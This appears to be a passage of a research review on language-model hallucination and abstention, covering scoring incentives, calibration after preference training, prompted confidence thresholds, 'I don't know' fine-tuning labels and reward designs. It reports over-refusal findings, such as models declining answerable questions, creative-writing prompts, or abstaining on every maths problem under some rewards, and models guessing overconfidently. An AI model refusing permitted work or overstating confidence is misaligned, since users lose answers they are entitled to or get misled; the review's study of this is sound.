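| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but would adopt it for all four after subtracting a point for each error. Scoring by accuracy alone therefore gives developers an incentive to reject the check, though the experiment doesn't test whether they act on it.

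There is evidence that developers do not always put accuracy scores first. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. Models from companies that compete on many of the same benchmarks also respond very differently to the nonsense questions in BullshitBench. Shared scoring rules cannot explain that difference, so other training choices must matter a great deal.

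The incentive to guess also explains answers about unknown facts better than answers to nonsense questions. A guess about a birthday might be right, but a question about a database's pyloric resonance has no right answer, so accuracy scores reward answering it only indirectly, if at all. A model trained mostly on questions with answers may learn that every question has one. Arena gives a similar explanation for why extra reasoning did not help on BullshitBench.

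### Preference for confident replies

Developers also train models on preferences. People or other models compare replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the judges prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know", the model will learn to sound confident.

WildBench's grading instructions contain such a preference. Kalai and colleagues also note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long but wrong answers to mathematical problems. Neither example comes from the preference data developers use in training, so these examples make the explanation plausible but don't test it.

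Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied this stage more directly, using four families of small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Moon gave the models 500 multiple-choice questions and measured overconfidence, the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus the share of questions it answered correctly. Overconfidence was higher after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning in all four families, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. A preference for confident answers would produce this result, but Moon compared existing models and did not vary the preferences, so something else in that stage could be responsible.

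### Calibration before and after later training

The best-known evidence of lost calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where the pretrained model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the model after reinforcement learning is less so. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 study in *Nature*, found a related change, with models avoiding fewer questions as they became larger and received more training to follow instructions.

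Open models from 2026 still become more confident in later training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured the margin by which a model favored its chosen answer over the alternatives. Training after the base model multiplied this margin by 2 to 20. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 on the fourth. The finished models typically gave their chosen answers a probability of 0.89 or more, well above their accuracy.

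In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, about the 2025 paper, Vempala blames later training for penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The talk's published summary calls the result "destroying calibration", but Moon's measurements suggest that much of the information in the models' scores survives. Preference training acted like multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number, which raises the leading probability without changing the order. When Moon corrected for this by dividing the scores by a suitable temperature, the calibration error before and after preference training differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The models also still separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as before.

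The type of training matters too. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematical problems. The first used supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions. The second used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right. The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token, a method called on-policy distillation.

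Li and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly a model's probabilities favoured a few tokens. They checked whether a model was more confident just before starting a problem it could solve than one it could not. They also had it attempt each problem many times, and compared a simple majority vote among all its answers with a vote among the 10% it had written most confidently.

| Version | Chance that a solvable problem has the higher confidence | Accuracy, all answers vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
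|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 59% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 64% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column. After reinforcement learning, the model was usually more confident at the start of problems it would fail to solve. Yet its confidence over a whole solution became the most useful of the four for choosing between answers. The useful information was still there after reinforcement learning, but in a different part of the reply.

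A reasoning model of this kind might therefore decide better whether to abstain after working on a problem than before. Li and colleagues did not test abstention, and all their results come from one small model and problems that have answers. Their measure of the model's confidence before a solution also depends on a single token. If training teaches a model to begin every solution in the same way, the probability of that opening may reveal little about the problem.

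### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks so that each question includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. They do not think adding more tests for hallucination would be enough, since the main benchmarks would still reward guessing. With the rule included, a model could guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. If a test penalised errors but its instructions left the penalty out, models that guess often and models that abstain often would do well under different penalties, and developers might never agree on which penalty to use.

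Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with the same four models, using thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The instructions told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below the threshold, and stated how much credit it would get for abstaining. They report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. Stating a penalty of 1 also raised the scores under that penalty, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

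However, at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. At a threshold of 0.75, a negative score means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models responded to the stated penalty but remained overconfident. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in an earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues where, according to Moon, it abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 0.1.

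When the prompt stated the rule, the consistency check improved every model's score, even with no penalty. The no-penalty result is less impressive because the researchers replaced the check with a different procedure in that case. When the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining.

Real users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out useful replies such as "I think it was in autumn, but I'm not sure."

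### Do open models follow the threshold?

Moon tested the same instructions on 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (three training stages from each of the four families) and on eight other models with up to 32 billion. The models answered 500 short factual questions. One version of the prompt contained only the scoring rule, and the other added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

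At a threshold of 0.75, this extra line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 models from 20% to 91%. The value of the threshold made almost no difference. The table shows how often some of the models abstained.

| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With extra line, t = 0.5 | With extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
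| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of the 12 models | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

With the rule alone, the 12 models abstained slightly less often when the threshold was higher, the opposite of what the rule requires. With the extra line, most already abstained on over 90% of the questions at t = 0.5, which left little room for an increase. Phi-4's rate could have risen much more, but it rose by less than 3 percentage points.

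Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one. With the rule alone, the 12 models broke this principle on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. The rule gives a model no reason to become more confident as the threshold rises, although a stated threshold might still change its confidence, which would make some of these reversals reasonable.

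The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than the threshold. At t = 0.75, the 12 models abstained on 24% of the questions when the prompt described the rule as points lost for errors. They abstained on 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of the rule, and on 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and told them to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer.

One possible reason is that the models did not know how likely their answers were to be right. Moon removed this uncertainty by showing each model its own answer and the probability that the answer was correct, then asking whether to give it or abstain under the rule. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 in a version that gave only the numbers, with no actual question or answer.

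Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 when they saw the probability, although Moon tested them on only 20 questions. Yet their abstention rates barely changed in the table. They could partly apply the rule to a probability in the prompt, but this did not carry over to questions where they had to judge for themselves what they knew.

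## Teaching "I don't know" with training examples

Developers can try to train a model to say "I don't know", rather than prompt it to, by adding questions with that target answer to its supervised fine-tuning data. This easily makes the reply more common. Teaching the model when to use it is harder and depends on which questions the developers choose.

If developers attach "I don't know" to 1,000 difficult chemistry questions and the model could have answered half of them, that half teaches it to say "I don't know" when it could give an answer. The model might also learn to decline chemistry questions in general, because it can recognise their topic more easily than it can recognise which ones it can't answer.

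### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how these choices affect Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. When a fine-tuning question is familiar, pretraining has already given the model some link between the question and its answer. When the question is unfamiliar, that link is mostly missing. The model can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions usually have. Kang and colleagues call the best such answer an intelligent "blind guess":

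P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples. L is the loss, sᵢ is the target answer for example i (or, in reinforcement learning, its reward rule), and P is a probability distribution over answers. "Argmin" selects the P with the smallest total loss. The guess is blind because P has to be the same for every question.

In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess, P, matches the proportions of the target answers. If 70 of 100 unfamiliar examples have the target "I don't know", the blind guess gives that reply a probability of 0.7. If all 100 targets are true answers, the blind guess is a random answer of the usual kind, such as a person's name. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned language model's default would come from its unfamiliar examples alone, whereas image classifiers drift towards a default based on their whole training set.

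They first tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They classed a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right option a probability below about 0.70. They trained one model on data where the target answers for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on data where half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

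The second test used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions without options. The pretrained model answered each question 12 times, and Kang and colleagues classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They then compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

| Training questions labelled "I don't know" | Effect as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
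| None | More wrong answers |
| The unfamiliar ones | More "I don't know" |
| The same number, chosen at random | No change in how often the model abstains |

The model with random labels was trained on "I don't know" just as often and learned to give that answer. But the label was equally common on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so nothing in the training data linked it to unfamiliarity.

These results come from one model, and the test questions resembled the training questions. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

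### The blind guess under rewards

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. Under one rule abstaining also cost 3 points, and under another it cost nothing. On MMLU, a random guess among four options earns an average of

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

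This is better than −3 but worse than 0. Under the second rule, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%. As questions became less familiar, the model trained under the first rule guessed at random more often, while the one trained under the second abstained more often. Both models started from a version that already abstained half the time, so they did not have to discover that option.

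For long answers, a plain "I don't know" often leaves out too much, because the model may know some of the facts. Kang and colleagues therefore trained Llama 2 to write short biographies and plot summaries, adding 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. Checking every fact during training would have been slow, so a second model, called a reward model, predicted the score.

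A reward model also makes a blind guess when it scores unfamiliar claims. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data mostly have high scores, it will give such claims high scores. The researchers avoided this by training a "conservative" reward model on Llama 2's own replies, which tend to be wrong, and so score badly, on subjects unfamiliar to Llama 2. They compared it with a reward model trained on replies from GPT-3.5.

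| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning gave a false answer about a yellow dog owned by a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model answered only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right. Some of the improvement may have a simpler cause, which is that the conservative reward model was trained on the same kind of text it later scored, while the ordinary one was trained on another model's writing.

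### Finding out what a model knows

Developers need to know which questions a model can answer before they can label the others "I don't know." *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) therefore built its "I don't know" training data specifically for the model it trained.

In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues had the model answer each training question once. They then added "I am sure" after the correct answer in the training data if the model had been right, and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. After this training, LLaMA-13B declined 96% to 98% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. Like BullshitBench, these sets contained no answerable questions, so the results don't show whether the model also declined questions it could have answered.

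A single attempt is also a poor test of knowledge. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning will then teach it to say that it is sure of those answers. A model can miss a question that it usually gets right, too.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S much more thoroughly, asking each question with ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and collecting both the most probable answer and random samples. The most probable answer was always right for 24% of the facts, which they classed as highly known, and sometimes right for 23%. For another 17%, only a sampled answer was ever right, and for the remaining 36% the model never gave the right answer.

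The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it got more of the other questions wrong. Its accuracy on new questions peaked at 43.0% and fell to 38.8% after long training. When the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of new questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong at its best without the replacement. Long training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

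Training on unknown facts may cause hallucinations by teaching a model to state things it has no basis for. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers another explanation, that new facts interfere with the ones a model has already stored. "I don't know" labels should help in either case, because they remove the unknown facts from the training data.

### How cautious the labels should be

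A more recent comparison shows how much needless abstention R-Tuning's labels can cause. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of questions: HaluEval (general knowledge), MedQA (medicine) and SciQ (science). The models gave an answer and could add a special "I don't know" token after it. One version was trained with R-Tuning's labels. The other version's labels included the token only for questions the model had failed in all five attempts, and its training gave more weight to questions the model had answered correctly more often.

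The table shows how often each version added the token. The rates for wrong answers follow from the published accuracy and precision.

| Questions | R-Tuning labels, right answers | R-Tuning labels, wrong answers | Graded labels, right answers | Graded labels, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 90% | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA | 75% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ | 44% | 74% | 4% | 22% |

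R-Tuning's labels made the model flag many of its right answers as uncertain. The graded labels largely fixed this, but the model then left many more of its wrong answers unflagged. On SciQ, it flagged fewer than a quarter of them. So part of the improvement came from the model flagging fewer answers overall.

Most of the drop in needless doubt seems to come from the stricter labels rather than the weighting. When the researchers gave every example the same weight, the rates of needless doubt were 22%, 42% and 8%, still far below those with R-Tuning's labels. Leaving the token out of the training data raised average accuracy slightly, from 37.0% to 39.2%.

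### Errors built on real associations

Even perfect labels may not be enough, because the model's internal states must also differ between the labelled questions and the others in a way it can use. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such a difference exists for one kind of error but is mostly missing for another.

Cheang and colleagues call a model's error an unassociated hallucination when it has little to do with the name in the prompt, as when a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". They call it an associated hallucination when the model uses a real association to give a wrong answer. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he lived and worked.

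To separate the two, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of real people. They stopped attention from carrying information from each person's name to later tokens, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

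They trained one version of the model to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions the original model had answered correctly, so it was no better at spotting associated errors than declining at random would have been.

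Training on associated errors also worked badly. The resulting model declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors, and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors.

Cheang and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the residual stream. When the model knows a name well, attention carries a lot of information about that person to the last token, where the model predicts the answer. This information differs from person to person, so the lists of numbers at the last token spread out. At layer 25, pairs of lists from correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, as did pairs from associated errors. When the name is obscure, less information arrives and the lists stay closer to what the question's standard wording produces. For pairs from unassociated errors, the average was about 0.5.

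Unassociated errors therefore form a cluster, and fine-tuning can link that cluster to "I don't know". Associated errors are scattered among the correct answers. On a measure of separation where 1 means distinct clusters and 0 means complete overlap, unassociated errors scored 0.40 against correct answers, and associated errors scored 0.00.

How the researchers sorted the errors explains some of this pattern. They defined associated errors by how strongly the name affected the output, so these errors had to resemble correct answers in that respect. The training result is harder to explain this way, because the model learned little even with 1,000 associated errors to learn from.

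Associated errors are mostly about well-known people. They made up 1% of answers about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% of answers about those with the most. Claude's false claim about Andrej Karpathy's paper looks like an associated error.

### Removing the claims a model doesn't know

Most chatbot training examples are longer than a trivia answer, and a model may know only some of the claims in an answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) edited such answers to fit what a particular model knew. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on 3,467 opening questions and answers from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers.

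The method, Recall Rewrite, uses GPT-5-mini to split each training answer into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim. Qwen answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

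One training answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen gave 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all matter and energy combined. Recall Rewrite removed the correct figure because none of Qwen's answers matched it. Overall, the method removed 21% of the factual claims and turned 302 answers into refusals.

Becker and colleagues also ran an experiment that fits the blind-guess idea well. They trained three models on the same prompts, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, and changed only which factual claims the ordinary answers contained. Then they asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

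| Known claims, as a share of factual claims in training answers | Biographies declined | True claims in the others |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 39% |

The same 302 refusals had a large effect in one case and almost none in another. If the ordinary answers in the training data are full of facts a model doesn't know, most of its unfamiliar examples still show a confident answer, so it learns to answer confidently when the input is unfamiliar. The number of refusals also matters. In another test, cutting them from 302 to 100 reduced the number of biographies the model declined to write from 252 to 66.

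### Results on UnknownBench

On UnknownBench, Recall Rewrite made Qwen more cautious but only slightly better at deciding when to abstain. The benchmark's three parts are FalseQA, with questions that have false premises; NEC, with questions about invented concepts; and RefuNQ, with real questions in which words are replaced by invented ones. Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so readers can also use the published precision to work out how often the models declined answerable ones.

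| Test | Unanswerable declined, ordinary training | Unanswerable declined, Recall Rewrite | Answerable declined, ordinary training | Answerable declined, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| NEC | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

The share of correct decisions rose by 3.8 percentage points on NEC and 2.6 on RefuNQ, but fell by 1.8 on FalseQA. Knowing which facts a model lacks seems to help less on questions with false premises, where the model may know every term.

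The method looks better on biographies. After Recall Rewrite, Qwen declined to describe 252 people. The ordinary version had described 248 of them, and for 224 of those, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. Only one of the 248 descriptions was mostly correct. In a test on a wider range of subjects, 8 of 55 refusals were for subjects the ordinary version had described mostly correctly. One was Lovenox, a blood thinner, about which the ordinary version had made 21 claims, all true.

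### When the labels are wrong

Some of these needless refusals probably come from mistakes in the training data. Of the 302 training answers that became refusals, 114 had lost at most a quarter of their factual claims, and 7 had lost none. One of the seven answered a simple logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza. Answers with program code were also much more likely to become refusals, even when the code was correct. After training, Qwen declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, where ignorance of facts should hardly matter.

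The test of what a model knows can also be unreliable. Recall Rewrite removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, but kept an almost identical claim that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw that year. The questions about the second claim mentioned Kraków, which ruled out one of Qwen's wrong answers.

Even a correct label can become out of date, because fine-tuning changes what a model can recall. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different sets of facts. Its accuracy on facts it had sometimes recalled correctly beforehand then ranged from 53% to 70%, depending on the training set. Long training on unknown facts alone reduced its accuracy on highly known facts to 56%. Labels based on the original model would have been wrong for many of these questions after fine-tuning.

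Each new model therefore needs its own labels. For Qwen, Recall Rewrite cost about $44 in GPT-5-mini fees, or just over one cent per example. At that rate, a million examples would cost nearly $13,000. Becker and colleagues say large training sets will need a cheaper method.

A model can also learn to abstain only when a prompt asks it to. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports training a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. Without this instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

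Other stages of training can also change the result. When Son and colleagues taught models safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second, the models became much worse at general tasks and gave fewer correct answers. The reverse order avoided this. Becker and colleagues also tested the official versions of OLMo 3 7B, which declined 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning.

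## Teaching abstention with rewards, and how it compares with a confidence filter

With supervised fine-tuning, developers must decide in advance which questions the model should answer with "I don't know". With reinforcement learning, they can set a score for abstaining, and the model learns when abstaining scores better than answering. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that withholds the model's least confident answers. In a comparison from October 2026, a trained filter did better than the reinforcement learning the researchers tried.

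### Right-or-wrong rewards

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reward encourages guessing, like a test scored only on accuracy.

A right-or-wrong reward discourages abstention in GRPO, a widely used training method. The model writes a group of replies to each question, and GRPO makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group with one abstention and one wrong answer. Both get the same score, so training favors neither. If the group also contains a right answer, even a lucky one, the abstention falls below the average and becomes less likely.

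Wei and colleagues instead give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The group of two then averages −0.5, so the abstention scores above average. In a group of any size, abstaining scores above average when wrong answers outnumber right ones, so this reward favours answering only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with the right-or-wrong reward, it quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely. With the three-way reward, it abstained more often in groups that had no right answer and less often in groups that had one.

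### The exploration problem

GRPO can only compare replies that the model generated. If "I don't know" is not among them, training cannot reward it, however large the penalty for errors.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show that a larger penalty for wrong answers can leave what a model learns unchanged. Their reward is 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the confidence a model should have before it answers. Suppose a model writes eight replies, two right and six wrong. At τ = 0.6, the rewards are 0.4 and −0.6, and the average is −0.35. At τ = 0.9, the rewards are 0.1 and −0.9, and the average is −0.65. Raising τ lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, so in both cases the right answers are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, and the model learns the same thing.

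If a model abstains in only 1% of its replies to a question, a group of eight replies contains an abstention only about 8% of the time, so reinforcement learning rarely has one to reward. Developers therefore often begin with supervised fine-tuning, so that the model already abstains sometimes when reinforcement learning starts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues did this, starting from a model that abstained half the time.

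### When a model always abstains

A model can also learn to abstain every time, because abstaining is much easier to learn than solving a hard problem. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback such as abstaining. They first trained a small network to find its way through mazes, with an easily reached safe square as the fallback. The network stopped using the safe square at c = 0.1, but at c = 0.3 or more it went there every time instead of solving the maze. A language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ended up abstaining on every maths problem in its training data at c = 0.4.

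Once a model almost always abstains, nearly every reply in a group has the same reward, so there is little left to learn from. Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

Suppose c is 0.4, and a model abstains 99.9% of the time and succeeds 0.1% of the time. Raising its success rate to 0.2% adds only 0.0006 to the average reward but 0.42 to the new formula, so a rare success has a much larger effect on training. The formula doesn't solve the exploration problem, because successes and abstentions still have to appear among the model's replies.

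With this method, the same Qwen model solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%. Arora and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base to follow instructions about how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, it answered wrongly 79.1% of the time at the least cautious setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

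The cautious model was still not very reliable when it answered. Assuming it attempted every problem at the least cautious setting, it solved 20.9% of all problems at that setting and 17.8% at the most cautious one. That would mean about a third of its answers at the most cautious setting were wrong, although the reward there (c = 0.8) favours answering only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

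### Fewer wrong answers, or just fewer answers?

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 of those answers wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 10%. If training has taught it when to abstain, its selective risk should fall as its coverage falls.

Wei and colleagues tested their reward on four sets of factual questions. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B without documents to consult. The selective risk can be calculated from the other figures.

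| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning and the three-way reward led to about the same number of abstentions. After R-Tuning, however, the model's selective risk was no lower than with a prompt alone, so its choice of when to abstain was no better than random. This happened even though the researchers added "I don't know" only to questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. With the three-way reward, the model lost only about one right answer and avoided 33 wrong ones per 100 questions.

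In one test where Llama could consult retrieved documents, the three-way reward also increased the share of right answers from 48.8% to 56.6% and reduced the share of wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%. The results were worse on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets. Without documents, the model trained with the three-way reward still answered 16.0% of questions incorrectly and only 8.2% correctly.

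### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues took a different approach. Their model always answers, but also states its confidence as a number, q, between 0 and 1. The reward is

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

The squared terms come from the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

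p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model gets the highest reward by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 30% confidence, it earns 0.09 on average, but if it states 90%, it loses 0.27 on average. It could also give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, but this earns 0, which is less than the honest answer earns.

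Giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would work if the reward measured only the accuracy of the stated confidence. That answer would lose nothing, while the honest 30% answer would lose 0.21 on average. The trick would also work if log loss, another common way to grade forecasts, replaced the squared terms, because the honest answer would then lose about 0.31 on average.

This reward partly avoids the exploration problem, because every reply contains a confidence that training can adjust. If a model gives the same wrong answer twice, with confidences of 90% and 40%, the rewards are −0.81 and −0.16, so training makes the lower confidence more likely.

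Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. One alternative in the table uses the right-or-wrong reward to train the model, then trains a second model to predict which answers are right.

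| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other tests, stated confidence was still wrong by 21 percentage points on average. The second model was nearly as well calibrated, but it had to be as large as the first. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the Brier-trained model did.

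Damani and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from the reward or from asking the model to discuss its uncertainty. Adding this discussion to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 without the discussion, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

A model trained this way relies on software to withhold answers below a chosen confidence. Developers can change that threshold without retraining the model. Arora and colleagues' own method instead trains the model itself to abstain. They compared the two approaches on mathematics problems, using two small Qwen3 models. At the same error rate, the models trained to abstain solved more problems. This is some evidence for rewarding abstention itself, though it comes from the researchers who developed that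 method.

### Questions with missing information

A model may need to abstain because the question is faulty, rather than because it lacks knowledge. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines x but not y, and asks for x² + y. A good reply would point out that y is undefined.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a reward for doing this. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 for "I don't know" and 1 if it also correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable question, it earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". (It could also earn a point on either kind of question for using the required format.)

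Under the last rule, the model loses a point if it admits that it doesn't know the answer to a sound question, whereas a guess earns 0 or 1. The training therefore teaches the model to recognise faulty questions, but also to guess when a sound question is too hard for it.

| Model | Right, answerable | "I don't know", answerable | "I don't know", unanswerable | Correct explanation, unanswerable |
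|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1 without the supervised stage | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Liang and colleagues conclude that this did not hurt its performance on answerable questions, because it got more of them right than the original model did. But compared with the same model trained without unanswerable questions, Abstain-R1 gave about 10 fewer right answers per 100 answerable questions and wrongly said "I don't know" to about 20 more.

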